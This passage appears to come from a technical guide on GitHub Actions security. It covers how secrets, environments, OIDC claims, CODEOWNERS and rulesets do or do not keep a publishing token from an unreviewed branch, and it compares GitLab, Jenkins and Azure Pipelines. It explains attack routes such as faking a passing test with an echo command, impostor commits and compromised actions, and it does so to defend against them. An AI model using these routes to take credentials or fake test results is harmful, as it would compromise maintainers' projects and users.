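| Organisation | Organisation owners | Runs from any branch of the repositories that the owners choose |
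| Environment | Repository administrators | Jobs that name the environment and satisfy its rules |

At every level, a workflow must name a secret to receive it, but anyone who can edit the workflow can add the name. Ordinary `pull_request` runs from forks and runs that Dependabot triggers get none of these secrets.

Organisation secrets suit credentials that many repositories need and that can do little damage. GitHub (2021) gives the example of a token that can only post status updates to the company's chat channels. The publishing token would be a poor choice because anyone with write access to any of the chosen repositories could take it.

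If secrets at different levels have the same name, the lowest level takes precedence, according to GitHub's *Secrets reference*. An environment's secret therefore overrides the repository's, but only for jobs that name the environment. If the maintainer copies the publishing token into an environment and forgets to delete the original repository secret, a job on the developer's branch can still get the token by not naming the environment. The maintainer should delete the original secret and replace the token, in case somebody has already copied it.

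### Keeping the publishing token in an environment

Suppose the maintainer creates an environment called `npm-release`, stores a new publishing token there and allows only the branch `main` to use it. The job that publishes the library then needs one extra line:

```yaml
jobs:
  publish:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    environment: npm-release
```

The developer can still push a branch with an edited workflow. If the edited job leaves out the `environment` line, it starts but doesn't receive the token. If it includes the line, GitHub checks the environment's rules first. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* says that this check compares the allowed branches with the run's `GITHUB_REF`, which records the branch, tag or pull request that the run belongs to. The run belongs to the developer's branch, which isn't an allowed one, so the job can't proceed.

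The "Selected branches and tags" setting protects the token when `main` is the only entry. The developer can't edit this setting because it is stored in the repository's settings. However, `main` must be protected too. If the developer can push to `main` directly, or merge a workflow edit that nobody else has reviewed, the token is exposed again.

The rule would block the maintainer's own releases, because the library's release workflow starts when someone publishes a release, and GitHub gives that run the release's tag as its reference, not `main`. Allowing every tag that starts with `v` would fix this, but people with write access can normally create tags, so the developer could put a `v` tag on an unreviewed commit and get the token.

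The maintainer could restrict who may create those tags. A simpler fix is to change the workflow so that someone starts it by hand from `main`. The developer could still start a release, but it would contain only what is already on `main`.

### Required reviewers

An environment can also require a person to approve each job. Administrators can list up to six people or teams as reviewers, who need only read access to the repository. The job waits and can't read the environment's secrets until one of them approves it.

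If the developer is on the list, they can approve their own run unless an administrator turns on the option to prevent self-review. That option is awkward for a project with one maintainer, because nobody else can approve the maintainer's releases. By default, administrators can also bypass an environment's rules. This changes little for the library, whose only administrator is entitled to publish it, but a company with many administrators may want to disable the bypass.

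The branch rule is the better main defence because it doesn't depend on anyone paying attention. A hurried reviewer may approve a job called "publish" without noticing that it came from an unfamiliar branch. Branch rules are also available to more projects. On GitHub's Free, Pro and Team plans, required reviewers work only in public repositories, but Pro and Team customers can use branch rules in private ones too.

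Owners can use an environment for a job that doesn't deploy anything, such as a test that needs a password. If they add `deployment: false` to the job's environment settings, GitHub applies the reviewer rule without recording a deployment.

Environments don't remove the danger of self-hosted runners, where a hostile job may steal a secret that GitHub correctly released to another job.

### Settings that let an unreviewed branch through

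Several plausible settings would give the developer's branch the publishing token despite the environment:

- *No restriction* lets every branch use the environment.
- *Protected branches only* does the same if the repository has no branch protection rules.
- *A broad name pattern*, such as `releases/*`, admits any branch with a matching name, and the developer can create one unless another rule prevents it.
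- *The pattern* `refs/pull/*/merge` admits runs triggered by `pull_request`. The developer can then add a publishing job to a workflow and run it by opening a pull request from a branch of the base repository.

"Protected branches only" is the easiest of these to misread, because an administrator would reasonably expect it to allow no branches when none are protected.

### How GitHub checks pull requests against the rules

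Until 8 December 2025, GitHub compared an environment's branch rule with the pull request's head branch, which the proposer created and named. It now compares the rule with the reference under which the run executes. For pull request 12, that reference is `refs/pull/12/merge` when `pull_request` or either of the two pull request review events triggers the run.

A pull request from the branch `releases/2.0` therefore no longer matches the pattern `releases/*`. Pushing to that branch still starts a run that matches, so the change doesn't make such a pattern safe.

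For `pull_request_target`, GitHub checks the branch rule against the default branch, so an environment that allows `main` allows every `pull_request_target` run, including one started by a stranger's pull request. The stranger can't add the `environment` line, since the workflow file also comes from the default branch. But if the maintainer had put that line in a job that builds contributors' code, the branch rule would let the job have the publishing token, because the rule checks only the run's reference and not where the job's code came from. A required reviewer would have a chance to stop the job.

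The change also broke some legitimate workflows, such as pull request tests that used an environment's secrets. GitHub suggests adding the new pull request pattern to the environment or changing the trigger, and removing the branch rules only as a last resort. Adding the pattern to `npm-release` would expose the publishing token to the developer. If the library's tests needed a password, the maintainer could create another environment for it and allow pull requests there, provided everyone with write access was entitled to use the password.

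In March 2026, GitHub (2026) announced plans to let owners tie a secret to a particular workflow file as well as to a branch or environment. A modified workflow would not receive the secret. Write access would also no longer include the right to manage secrets. GitHub aimed to release both changes within about six months, but owners can't rely on either until it is available in their repository.

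### Credentials based on the run's identity

A project can avoid storing some secrets at all. OpenID Connect (OIDC) is a standard way for one service to vouch for an identity to another, and GitHub Actions uses it as follows:

1. A job with the permission `id-token: write` requests an identity token from GitHub.
2. GitHub issues a signed token that contains claims about the run, such as its repository, branch and workflow.
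3. The job sends the token to an outside service, such as a cloud provider or a package registry.
4. The service checks GitHub's signature and compares the claims with conditions that the project's owners have set there.
5. If they match, the service gives the job a credential that soon expires.

If no publishing token is stored, the developer has nothing to copy and use months later. But the developer can still add `id-token: write` to a workflow on any branch and request an identity token there. GitHub will sign the token, and its claims will correctly name the developer's branch, so the protection depends on whether the publishing service checks those claims.

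The most important claim is the subject, a line of text such as `repo:octocat/my-repo:ref:refs/heads/main`. GitHub's *OIDC token claims* describes validating it as essential. For the JavaScript library, the possible checks compare as follows:

| What the registry checks | Can the developer's unreviewed branch publish? |
|---|---|
| Repository | Yes |
| Repository and workflow file name | Yes, by editing the release workflow on the branch |
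| Repository and branch `main` | No, but other workflows on `main` may be able to |
| Repository and environment `npm-release` | No, if the environment admits only `main` |
| Repository, branch, workflow and environment | No |

Checking all four is safest. If the registry checks only the branch, a flaw in an unrelated workflow on `main` can let an attacker publish a package, provided that workflow may request identity tokens. When a job names an environment, GitHub's default subject contains the environment's name instead of the branch. A service that checks only this subject relies on the environment's own rules, so the "No restriction" setting would give the developer access here too. GitHub (2022) introduced an option for administrators to change which claims the subject includes, for a whole organisation or a single repository.

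If the library's owner gave up their account name, someone else could register it, create a repository with the old name and obtain tokens with the old subject, which any service that still trusted that subject would accept. To prevent this, GitHub (2026) added permanent ID numbers to the subject for repositories created, renamed or transferred after 15 July 2026. Owners of other repositories have to opt in and update the conditions at the outside service to match.

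Accurate claims don't stop an attacker who can push to the branch that the service trusts. At AsyncAPI, the attacker pushed to such a branch, and the registry accepted the project's genuine identity.

### Permissions that every step shares

The `GITHUB_TOKEN` needs its own limits, because a job holds it even when it uses no other secret. *Granite*, a 2025 paper discussed below, lists fourteen kinds of access that a workflow can set, including access to the repository's contents, pull requests and packages. Most can be set to `read`, `write` or `none`. If a workflow sets any of them, GitHub sets the rest to `none`. Like OWASP, GitHub advises owners to keep the default permissions low and raise them only for jobs that need more.

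These limits do little against the developer, who can edit them on a branch. They are more useful when the workflow is genuine but one of the actions it uses is malicious. In that case, the action's code gets whatever access the job's token allows.

GitHub gives each job one token that all its steps can use, so a workflow can't set permissions for individual steps. *Granite* (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, 2025) illustrates the problem with a workflow adapted from the `activeadmin` project. One step fetches the code, another lists the files that a pull request changed, and a third checks their style and comments on the pull request. Only the style checker needs to write to pull requests, but the job must grant that permission to all three steps. An attacker who altered the action that lists files could use that permission to approve a pull request.

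That action is `tj-actions/changed-files`, which attackers compromised in March 2025 so that it printed credentials to the logs of workflows that used it. Moazen and colleagues cite an estimate of over 23,000 affected repositories.

Owners can split the steps into separate jobs, each with its own token. GitHub already supports this, but the jobs run on different machines and have to pass files to one another, which makes the workflow longer and harder to maintain.

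### Granite

Granite, which first appeared in December 2025, enforces permissions for each step without splitting the job. It is a modified version of GitHub's runner that keeps the real `GITHUB_TOKEN` in a separate container. Each step gets a substitute token that works only while the step is running. When a step sends a request to GitHub, a controller checks whether the step's policy grants the permission the request needs. If it does, the controller replaces the substitute with the real token and forwards the request. A step that bypasses the controller has only the substitute, which GitHub doesn't accept.

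To estimate how many jobs this could help, Moazen and colleagues examined 12,915 jobs from popular repositories, using a public database of the permissions that common actions need. In 5,986 jobs (46.3%), at least one step would hold a permission that only another step needed, even if the owners had given the job the smallest set of permissions it could work with. These figures come from a revised version of the paper that uses data from October 2026.

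The 46.3% figure is a poor guide to how many jobs are dangerous, because many of those excess permissions may be harmless. When the researchers ran 39 of the affected jobs and recorded what each step used, 38 still had excess permissions. That number fell to 14 when they ignored three kinds of read access that everyone has on a public repository.

The results on enforcement are stronger:

- *Attacks.* The researchers planted malicious code in actions used by ten jobs. All ten attacks worked on the ordinary runner, and Granite blocked all of them.
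- *Write access.* In 42 jobs with excess permissions, an average of six steps had write access and one needed it. Granite would remove it from the other five, a reduction of about 83.3%.
- *Compatibility.* Of 48 jobs, 39 ran on both runners and eight failed on both. One worked only on the ordinary runner, because it needed a kind of access to the machine that Granite withholds for safety.
- *Speed.* Steps took 7.9% longer on average with enforcement on.

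The test included only ten attacks, and Granite's designers created them. Some of the attacks were attempts to evade the system, for instance by searching for the real token or contacting GitHub directly.

Granite also needs a policy for each step. It can propose one by monitoring workflow runs, but the policy covers only what the steps did during those runs. If a step later needs a permission it hadn't used before, Granite refuses the request and the job may fail. If an action was already malicious during monitoring, the proposed policy will include the permissions it misused, so a person has to review the policy before enforcing it.

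The larger obstacle for open-source projects is that Granite works only on self-hosted runners, which GitHub says public repositories should almost never use. Granite also protects only the `GITHUB_TOKEN`, so it would not have limited the use of the personal access token stolen from Trivy, and it would not stop the developer from using the JavaScript library's publishing token.

### Dependabot's reduced trust

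Dependabot pushes each proposed update to a branch of the base repository and opens a pull request from there. If GitHub granted secrets based only on which repository held the branch, Dependabot's runs would get the same ones as a developer's runs.

In March 2021 GitHub began giving workflows triggered by Dependabot a read-only token to guard against malicious dependencies, and compared the change to its restrictions on forks. Dependabot chooses the version to propose, but the package's publisher wrote the code, which can run as soon as a test workflow installs it. The publisher has no right to the repository's credentials, so under the working rule the run shouldn't have them either.

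The restriction disrupted existing automation, and owners asked for a way to restore it. Since October 2021, owners have been able to raise the token's permissions for these runs with the `permissions` key. They can also store separate Dependabot secrets. For example, the maintainer of the JavaScript library could give Dependabot's runs a password that only allows them to download private packages, without exposing the publishing token.

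Dependabot was thus an early example of an automated author that can push branches without getting the credentials that usually come with write access. But the reduced trust applies only to runs that Dependabot triggers. If the developer pushes another commit to Dependabot's branch, the new run counts as the developer's and can use the repository's secrets while installing the same package. Once the maintainer merges the update, the next release run installs that package on the machine that publishes the library.

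## Who may change a workflow file

An environment can keep the publishing token away from the developer's branch, but the developer can still edit the workflow there. Three separate controls determine what such an edit can do:

- *Push.* Who may add a commit that changes a workflow file to the repository?
- *Merge.* Who must approve the change before it reaches a protected branch such as `main`?
- *Execution.* Which version of the file does GitHub run in the meantime?

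In the JavaScript library, anyone with write access can push an edited workflow to a new branch. The `push` and `pull_request` triggers then use the edited file, while `pull_request_target` uses the one on the default branch.

Many projects protect their workflow files by giving them a code owner, a person or team whose review GitHub requests when a pull request changes certain paths. This review controls only the merge. If a developer pushes a branch with an edited workflow that starts on `push`, GitHub runs it even if a maintainer would never have approved it. Code-owner review can therefore stop a bad edit from reaching `main`, where it would affect releases and everyone else's pull requests, but it can't protect a repository secret from a developer who can push a branch.

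### Setting up code-owner review

Owners list the reviewers in a text file named CODEOWNERS. For the JavaScript library it could contain two lines:

```
*.js       @developer
/.github/  @maintainer
```

The second line makes the maintainer the owner of everything in the `.github` folder, including the workflow files. The order of the lines matters because the last matching line takes precedence, according to GitHub's *About code owners*. If someone later added `*.yml @developer` at the bottom, the developer would become the owner of every workflow file whose name ends in `.yml`.

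Mistakes in the file can also leave workflows without an owner. GitHub skips any line with invalid syntax, and it assigns nobody if the named user doesn't exist or lacks write access. The maintainer should open the file on GitHub's website after each change, because GitHub highlights errors there.

The file by itself only produces review requests, which a colleague can ignore. To make the review compulsory, an administrator must require approval from code owners. This requirement can be set in an older branch protection rule or in a ruleset, which is a named list of rules on pushing to or merging into chosen branches.

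With the rule on, one owner's approval is enough even if the line names several people, so adding owners makes approval easier to get. An organisation that wants several people to check its release workflow can use another rule, described in GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*, which can require up to ten approvals from a particular team for changes to chosen paths. Personal repositories can't use it because they have no teams.

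The CODEOWNERS file needs an owner too. Otherwise the developer could remove the maintainer's line in one pull request, with a colleague's approval, and edit the workflows in the next. The library's `/.github/` line already covers CODEOWNERS if the maintainer keeps the file in that folder.

GitHub also accepts a CODEOWNERS file in the repository's top folder or in `docs`, but a copy in `.github` takes precedence. If the maintainer kept the file in the top folder and owned only `/.github/workflows/`, a colleague could approve a pull request that added a CODEOWNERS file to `.github`, and that file would override the original. Owning the whole `.github` folder prevents this.

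A proposer can't avoid the maintainer's review by removing them from CODEOWNERS in the same pull request that edits a workflow, because GitHub reads CODEOWNERS from the base branch, even for pull requests from forks. But each branch has its own copy of the file. If the maintainer created the `1.x` branch before adding CODEOWNERS, workflow edits on `1.x` have no code owner until the maintainer adds the file there. The ruleset must also cover `1.x`.

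### Stale approvals and bypass lists

By default, an approval remains valid when a developer pushes more commits to the pull request. The developer could ask a maintainer to approve a spelling correction, then add a workflow edit and merge both.

GitHub offers two settings against this. One dismisses approvals whenever the proposed changes differ from those the reviewer approved. The other keeps old approvals but requires an approval from someone other than the last person to push. GitHub recommends the first for owners who worry about people adding unapproved content to approved pull requests. It is also the better choice for workflow files, because under the second a colleague might approve the new commit while the maintainer's old approval still satisfies the code-owner rule. The drawback is that updating the branch can also dismiss an approval, so reviewers may have to approve again.

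Houwing notes that a workflow's approval of a pull request used to be enough to satisfy a "required approvals" rule. On a repository that still allows this, the developer could push a workflow that approves their own pull request. That approval shouldn't satisfy the code-owner rule, because the workflow isn't a code owner, but administrators should still turn off workflows' permission to approve pull requests.

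Rulesets also have a bypass list, which can include roles, teams and apps. Anyone on the list can merge a workflow edit without the required review, and so can anyone who steals the credentials of a listed app.

The library's maintainer probably has to be on the list, because GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests and there is no other code owner. A second code owner would remove the need for this exception.

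When several rulesets cover the same branch, the most restrictive version of each rule applies, according to GitHub's *About rulesets*. An administrator can therefore put code-owner review in its own ruleset with a very short bypass list, and let more people or apps bypass less important rules. Anyone with read access can view a repository's active rulesets, so developers and auditors can check the rules without asking an administrator.

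### Stopping the push

Owners have to block the push to stop an edited workflow from running on the developer's branch. A push ruleset can do this by refusing every commit, on any branch, that changes a file in `.github/workflows`. The edited file never reaches GitHub, so it can't start a run. GitHub's *Push Rules are now generally available, and updates to custom properties* (2024) lists limiting changes to Actions workflows as one use of push rules.

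Push rulesets work only in private and internal repositories, on the Team plan or higher, so the JavaScript library can't use one. A push ruleset also covers every fork of its repository, and only people who can bypass it in the original can bypass it in a fork.

The rule blocks an edit outright instead of sending it for review. In GitHub's *Push rule private beta!* discussion, one early user who had been looking for a way to protect pipeline definitions thought the rule was a simple solution to a real problem, but could imagine it making contributions harder. For example, a developer whose bug fix needs a newer JavaScript runtime would have to ask someone on the bypass list to change the workflow.

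Owners can exempt certain paths from the rule, a feature that GitHub's *Push rules in rulesets now support path exceptions* (2026) announced as a public preview in August. Exemptions suit large files or particular file types better than workflows. A developer who can edit even one workflow file can make it request any secret stored at the repository level, so exempting a harmless-looking workflow would defeat the rule's purpose.

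Public repositories can get a similar result from ordinary rulesets. The maintainer could forbid creating branches and tags, and require a pull request for every change to existing branches. The developer would then have to work from a fork, where the fork restrictions apply. Dependabot and other tools that push their own branches would need to be on the bypass list. This is very inconvenient for a small team, and it is usually simpler to protect the publishing token by keeping it in an environment.

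### The permission for tokens and apps

GitHub requires automated tools to have a permission beyond ordinary write access before they can add or change a workflow file. Classic personal access tokens need the `workflow` scope, while fine-grained tokens and GitHub Apps need the "Workflows" permission.

Owners can't give the `GITHUB_TOKEN` permission to change workflow files. An attacker who steals the token in a pwn request can't use it to rewrite the release workflow, but may be able to change `package.json` or the library's source code, which the release workflow will run.

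A classic token without the `workflow` scope can still push a workflow file if an identical file exists at the same path on another branch of the repository. Someone with such a token could copy a faulty workflow from the `1.x` branch to a new one, so removing old versions is worthwhile even when nobody uses them.

The limit applies to the credential rather than the person holding it, so a developer with write access can edit a workflow on GitHub's website without the extra permission. Requiring a separate permission is most useful for automation, because it can be withheld from bots that don't need it, such as one that updates translations.

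### A pull request that passes its own check

Suppose a ruleset on `main` requires the check `test` to pass, and accepts it only from GitHub Actions. The contributor opens a pull request with a bug fix that breaks one of the tests. Instead of correcting the fix, they change the last line of the test workflow:

```diff
-      - run: npm test
+      - run: echo "All tests passed"
```

The pull request now passes:

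1. GitHub creates the merge commit, which contains the edited workflow.
2. The trigger is `pull_request`, so GitHub runs the workflow from that commit.
3. The `echo` command prints its message and ends with exit code zero.
4. GitHub Actions reports success under the name `test`, which satisfies the rule.

Requiring the check to come from GitHub Actions doesn't help, because this one did.

The contributor can't restore the original line before the merge, because a new commit starts a new run and the check would fail. The edit therefore stays visible to reviewers until the merge. If the `.github` folder has a code owner and the ruleset requires their review, the maintainer has to approve that line. Without the code-owner rule, any colleague with write access could approve the pull request after reading only the bug fix.

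Merging the edit puts the altered workflow on `main`, so every later pull request based on it will also pass without testing until somebody notices.

### A required workflow in another repository

Organisations on GitHub Enterprise Cloud can require a particular workflow to succeed, instead of a check with a particular name. The workflow file can be in a different repository, and an administrator can choose its version by branch, tag or commit identifier, according to GitHub's *Requiring workflows with Repository Rules is generally available* (2023).

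Suppose the JavaScript library belonged to such an organisation, and the maintainer moved the test workflow to a repository named `ci-policy`, to which neither the contributor nor the developer can write. Changing the workflow in the library's own repository would no longer affect the required test, and adding another job named `test` wouldn't help the contributor either. In the configuration format of Safe Settings, a tool for managing GitHub settings from files, a required workflow has a repository number and a file path, whereas a required check has only a name and, optionally, an app number.

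The protection now depends on who can change the file in `ci-policy`. If the rule points to a branch, anyone who can change that branch can alter the test for every repository the rule covers. Pointing the rule to an exact commit prevents this, but an administrator then has to update the rule each time the tests are improved. People on the ruleset's bypass list may also be able to merge without the workflow.

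Required workflows support the `pull_request`, `pull_request_target` and `merge_group` triggers, according to GitHub's *Requiring workflows with rulesets now supports the pull_request_target trigger*. The `merge_group` trigger starts a run when a change enters a merge queue, where GitHub tests approved changes before merging them in turn. The library's tests should use `pull_request`, because moving a workflow to another repository doesn't make it safe to run a fork's code with secrets.

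The table shows who can use each of the controls described so far.

| Control | Public repository | Private repository |
|---|---|---|
| Code-owner review | Any plan | Pro, Team or Enterprise |
| Branch and tag rulesets | Any plan | Pro, Team or Enterprise |
| Path restrictions on pushes | Not available | Team or Enterprise |
| Required workflows | Enterprise Cloud | Enterprise Cloud |

Most volunteer projects therefore have to rely on code-owner review to catch a pull request that edits its own check. They could also require a check from an outside CI service whose instructions the pull request can't change.

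### What a protected workflow still runs

When it introduced required workflows, GitHub (2023) wrote that they guarantee that contributions follow the organisation's CI policies. The guarantee covers the workflow file but not the files that the workflow calls.

Suppose the workflow in `ci-policy` checks out the pull request and runs `make test`. The contributor leaves every workflow alone and changes the Makefile:

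```make
test:
	@echo "All tests passed"
```

The required workflow runs exactly as its owners wrote it, but it calls `make`, which runs the contributor's instructions, prints the message and returns zero. The contributor controlled what the command did without being able to choose the command itself. Editing the "test" entry in `package.json` would have the same effect on `npm test`.

The maintainer can make cheating harder by calling the test program directly from the workflow, so that neither the Makefile nor `package.json` determines the command. The contributor could still delete the failing test. The workflow could prevent that by taking the tests from `main`, but it would then skip any new tests in the pull request and fail any pull request that changes the library's behaviour on purpose.

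Even with the old tests in place, the library's code often runs in the same process as the tests, so a malicious change could end that process with exit code zero before the tests finish. No choice of workflow file can make the result fully trustworthy when the code under test is hostile. These measures still have some value because they force a cheat into places where it looks odd. A reviewer is more likely to question a library function that ends the whole program than a small edit to a Makefile.

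### Which files to own

Owners could respond by giving a code owner to every file that affects what CI runs. In a typical JavaScript project there are many:

| Files | What they control | How often people change them |
|---|---|---|
| Workflows and actions in `.github` | The steps of each run | Rarely |
| Build and release scripts | What those steps do | Sometimes |
| Tool configuration, such as `.npmrc` or a linter's settings | Where packages come from and which plugins load | Sometimes |
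| `package.json` and `package-lock.json` | Test commands and dependencies | With most dependency updates |
| Tests | What counts as success | In most pull requests |

Owning the first group adds little review work. If the maintainer owned all five, almost every pull request would wait for their review, including routine updates from Dependabot. A maintainer with a long queue is likely to read each change less carefully, and the few dangerous edits would be harder to spot among hundreds of ordinary ones.

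Path restrictions would be stricter still. *7 Cool Things You Can Do with GitHub Rulesets* (ghsioux, 2025) suggests using them for `package.json` and for `requirements.txt`, the equivalent list in many Python projects. This tightly controls dependencies, but a developer who wanted to add one would need somebody on the bypass list to do it. For most teams, code-owner review of `package.json` is a better compromise because anyone can still propose the change.

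The maintainer can reduce the number of files to protect by moving the scripts that CI uses into `.github/scripts`, where the existing CODEOWNERS line covers them. The maintainer should probably own `package.json` too, because the release workflow may run its commands with the publishing token. Tests and linter settings can go through ordinary review. A reviewer might miss a deleted test, but that would weaken the check more than it would endanger the credentials.

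### Code that workflows fetch from elsewhere

A project's review rules don't cover changes in other people's repositories. The line `uses: actions/checkout@v6` fetches an action that GitHub maintains, and many workflows also use actions from strangers. If an action's owner moves the tag to new code, the next run executes that code without anyone on the project approving it.

This happened with two actions that automate work on issues and comments, both from the actions-cool organisation. According to SC Media's *Compromised GitHub Actions re-enabled, posing supply chain risks*, they were disabled on 18 May 2026 because they stole credentials from CI runs. They became available again on 16 September with the malicious code still in them. Workflows that referred to them by version tag started running that code again, without any change to the workflow files. Such workflows typically run daily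 or whenever someone opens an issue or pull request, so many affected repositories probably ran the code within a day.

Pinning an action to a commit from before the compromise prevents this. The workflow has to give the full 40-character identifier because GitHub stopped accepting shortened ones in 2021.

When a pull request changes a pin, the maintainer should check that the new commit identifier belongs to a release of the real action. Houwing describes a weakness called an impostor commit, which the security company Chainguard demonstrated in 2023. An attacker can fork an action, push a malicious commit to the fork, and refer to that commit as though it belonged to the original. A pull request that claims to update `actions/checkout` could therefore name the right repository and still point to the attacker's code.

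Administrators can require pinning for a repository or an organisation, and GitHub then fails any workflow that uses an unpinned action. According to the Eclipse Foundation's *Stop trusting mutable references*, workflows can still refer to reusable workflows by tag under this policy. A pinned action may also call a second action by tag, and the second action's owner can move that tag.

Reusable workflows need the same care as actions. They save teams from copying the same steps into many repositories, but they don't force a pull request to run those steps. A reusable workflow runs only if a workflow in the project calls it, and under `pull_request` the contributor can edit that workflow and remove the call. Owners may mistake reusable workflows for required workflows because the steps of both can be in another repository.

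### Workflow lockfiles

GitHub's lockfiles, which entered public preview on 14 October 2026, close the gap left by actions that call other actions. According to GitHub (2026), they also record the dependencies of reusable workflows. They are available on the Free, Team and Enterprise Cloud plans.

Van Kemenade (2026), in *Lock your GitHub Actions*, shows how he added a lock file to a project. He installed an extension for GitHub's command-line tool and ran `gh actions-lock`, which replaced the long commit identifiers in his workflow with readable tags such as `v7.0.1` and wrote the identifiers to `.github/workflows/actions.lock`. The entry for the checkout action, for example, records the tag, the commit identifier, and the ID numbers of the action's repository and its owner.

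Owners can add workflows to the lockfile one at a time. Once they add a workflow, every action it uses must have an entry. Administrators can also turn on the "Require lockfile" policy for a repository, an organisation or an enterprise.

In March 2026, GitHub first proposed storing the locks in a `dependencies:` section of each workflow file. In GitHub's feedback thread, *Help Shape Workflow Dependency Locking*, the maintainer of the workflow scanner zizmor asked for a separate file shared by all workflows. He also asked GitHub to plan to make locks compulsory, because most users won't turn on an optional protection. GitHub adopted the separate file but left locking optional unless an administrator requires it.

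The JavaScript library's CODEOWNERS line for `/.github/` already covers the file. For automatic updates, van Kemenade recommends waiting before accepting new versions (a "cooldown") so that others have time to discover a malicious one.

A lockfile protects a project from people who control the actions it uses, but not from people who can edit the project's own files. A developer with that access can change a workflow on a branch and regenerate the lockfile there so that it records a malicious action. GitHub warns that a lockfile doesn't determine whether a dependency is safe, and tells owners to review each dependency before locking it.

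GitHub also recommends a CI job that checks whether the lockfile is up to date. Van Kemenade put his in an existing workflow that runs on `push` and `pull_request`. The job fails if the lockfile doesn't match the workflows or if GitHub's tool can no longer verify a recorded commit. It helps catch mistakes, but a pull request can edit this job just as it can edit the library's tests, so the maintainer still has to review changes to it.

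Locking every action also doesn't fix the version of every program that a run uses. In an online discussion of gjtorikian's *Gh-actions-lockfile*, an independent tool for locking actions, the commenter woodruffw pointed out that many actions choose a tool's version while they run. For example, `setup-python` may use the copy of Python already on the runner or download a newer release. Two runs with the same lockfile can therefore test the same code with different versions of Python, unless the workflow's author specifies an exact version.

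## How other CI systems draw the boundary

Comparing GitHub with five other CI systems helps to show which of its difficulties come from its own design and which would affect any service that runs code from strangers. GitLab, like GitHub, hosts code and runs CI on it. Azure Pipelines is Microsoft's CI service. Jenkins, Prow and Zuul are open-source programs that organisations usually run on their own machines.

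The same pull request can serve as a test for all five. Suppose the contributor's bug fix needs a newer JavaScript runtime, so the pull request changes both the library's code and the file that sets which runtime CI installs. The maintainer wants to know whether the edited file works before merging. CI must not expose the publishing token to the contributor, or to the developer if they propose the same change from a branch.

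### GitLab: run the change in the fork

GitLab calls a pull request a merge request and a CI run a pipeline. Projects define their pipelines in `.gitlab-ci.yml` and store credentials in variables. According to GitLab's *Merge request pipelines*, a merge request from a fork starts a pipeline in the fork, using the fork's version of the file, its computing resources and its variables. The contributor controls everything that runs, but the pipeline has only the contributor's own credentials. GitHub instead runs the contributor's workflow in the base repository, so it has to withhold the owners' credentials.

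When a test needs a password or a machine that only the original project has, a member of that project can start the pipeline there. This run still takes `.gitlab-ci.yml` from the fork's branch, but it uses the original project's variables and the member's permissions. Starting it is therefore much riskier than approving a fork's run on GitHub, which doesn't release any secrets. GitLab shows a warning that the member must accept, unless they start the run through the API or with `/rebase`. Owners can also turn off these runs.

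GitLab knew the risk when it designed the feature. GitLab's *Allow fork pipelines to run in parent project* explains that GitLab had kept fork pipelines out of the parent project because they would expose its runners and variables. *Allow parent project's developers to create pipelines for merge requests* proposed that a member start the pipeline manually, so that they could first check for code that steals secrets. The proposal acknowledged that outsiders would have to ask a member to run their tests.

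Protected variables limit what a careless member can expose. A merge request pipeline can use them only if its source and target branches are both protected and in the same project, and the person who triggers it can push or merge to the target. If the maintainer stored the publishing token as a protected variable, no fork could read it, and the developer's new branch could read it only if a rule protected that branch. Any branch can read ordinary variables, so the developer has the same access to them as to a GitHub repository secret.

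GitLab also lets owners keep the CI file in another project, where the developer may have no write access. On its most expensive plan, pipeline execution policies can add centrally written jobs to many projects' pipelines. Like GitHub's required workflows, both features protect the pipeline definition but not the repository scripts it calls.

### Jenkins: use the owners' file

Jenkins reads its instructions from a file called the Jenkinsfile. If the author of a pull request isn't trusted, Jenkins ignores their edits to that file and uses the base branch's version, as CloudBees' *Why Jenkinsfile changes Are Not Reflected in PR Build* explains. CloudBees, which sells a commercial edition of Jenkins, considers changing the Jenkinsfile equivalent to changing the job's configuration.

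Jenkins administrators choose whose pull requests from forks to trust. For GitHub repositories, they can trust everyone, nobody, contributors to the repository, or people with write permission. Under the last option, Jenkins queries GitHub to check whether the pull request's author can push to the repository. Harte's *Support a trusted list of fork authors in GitHub Branch Source Plugin* requests an additional option to trust a list of named people, because some CI specialists need to edit the Jenkinsfile but don't have write access.

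The policy decides whose Jenkinsfile runs, not whether the build runs, and this is easy to misunderstand. One user reported to Jenkins that it had built a stranger's pull request even though the policy trusted only people with write permission. The user then switched to trusting nobody, but that probably didn't prevent such builds. In Jenkins' *Block PRs from forks from untrusted users*, the developer Jesse Glick writes that the plugin ignores the untrusted edit to the Jenkinsfile but lets the build proceed. The only way he knew to prevent the build was to ignore every pull request from a fork.

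An untrusted build therefore combines the owners' instructions with the contributor's code, like a `pull_request_target` workflow that checks out a fork. Schwarz points out in *Misleading documentation for permissions* that an attacker can still change a file that the original Jenkinsfile calls. The build is safe only if the Jenkinsfile keeps valuable credentials away from that code. Pwn requests are not unique to GitHub, although GitHub's trigger made them easy to create.

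Jenkins has a partial remedy, the `readTrusted` step. According to Jenkins' *Class ReadTrustedStep*, the step does not load a file that an untrusted pull request has modified. This can protect a script that the Jenkinsfile loads through the step, but not the contributor's tests, which have to come from the pull request.

In the case of the runtime change, Jenkins tests the bug fix with the old runtime, and the build fails. The maintainer can't try the new Jenkinsfile without merging it or copying it into their own pull request. A feature request to Jenkins describes this problem and is still listed as unresolved. The Jenkins project has had this problem too. CJ reported in *jenkinsci/trilead-ssh2 ci currently broken on archive artifact step* that a library's CI had been failing since July 2025 and that the proposed repair needed manual intervention because Jenkins was using the Jenkinsfile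 from the main branch.

Still, administrators have good reason not to run strangers' Jenkinsfiles. Jenkins runs these scripts in a sandbox, but Jenkins (2026) announced a fix for a flaw that let anyone who could supply a sandboxed script run any code on the controller, the central server. Mistakes in the trust policy can have the same effect as trusting everyone. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2024-28152*, the default policy for Bitbucket Server repositories used to accept Jenkinsfile changes from users without write access.

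### Azure Pipelines: put the rule on the resource

Azure Pipelines treats forks more like GitHub does. It builds pull requests from forks by default, using the pipeline file in the pull request, but withholds secrets and protected resources from those builds. The contributor can therefore test the new runtime without getting access to the publishing token.

Owners can weaken this with two settings, one that makes secrets available to fork builds and one that gives those builds the same permissions as regular ones. Microsoft recommends leaving both off. Even if owners release secrets, Azure still restricts the build's access token, according to Microsoft's *Other security considerations for Azure Pipelines*. Owners can also require a team member to comment before a pull request is built, which gives someone a chance to read the code. CircleCI has a similar setting for passing secrets to forks,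 and in its *Security advisory*, it tells most projects to turn it off.

The developer is a harder case. Cooper (2020), then a product manager at Microsoft, warned that a user who controls a pipeline's definition "can escalate their own privileges", because the build service may have more access than the user. Azure addresses this by restricting the use of protected resources, which include environments, groups of secret variables, pools of build machines and service connections (stored logins to outside services). Owners can choose which pipelines may use each resource and add checks that must succeed before a stage that needs it can start.

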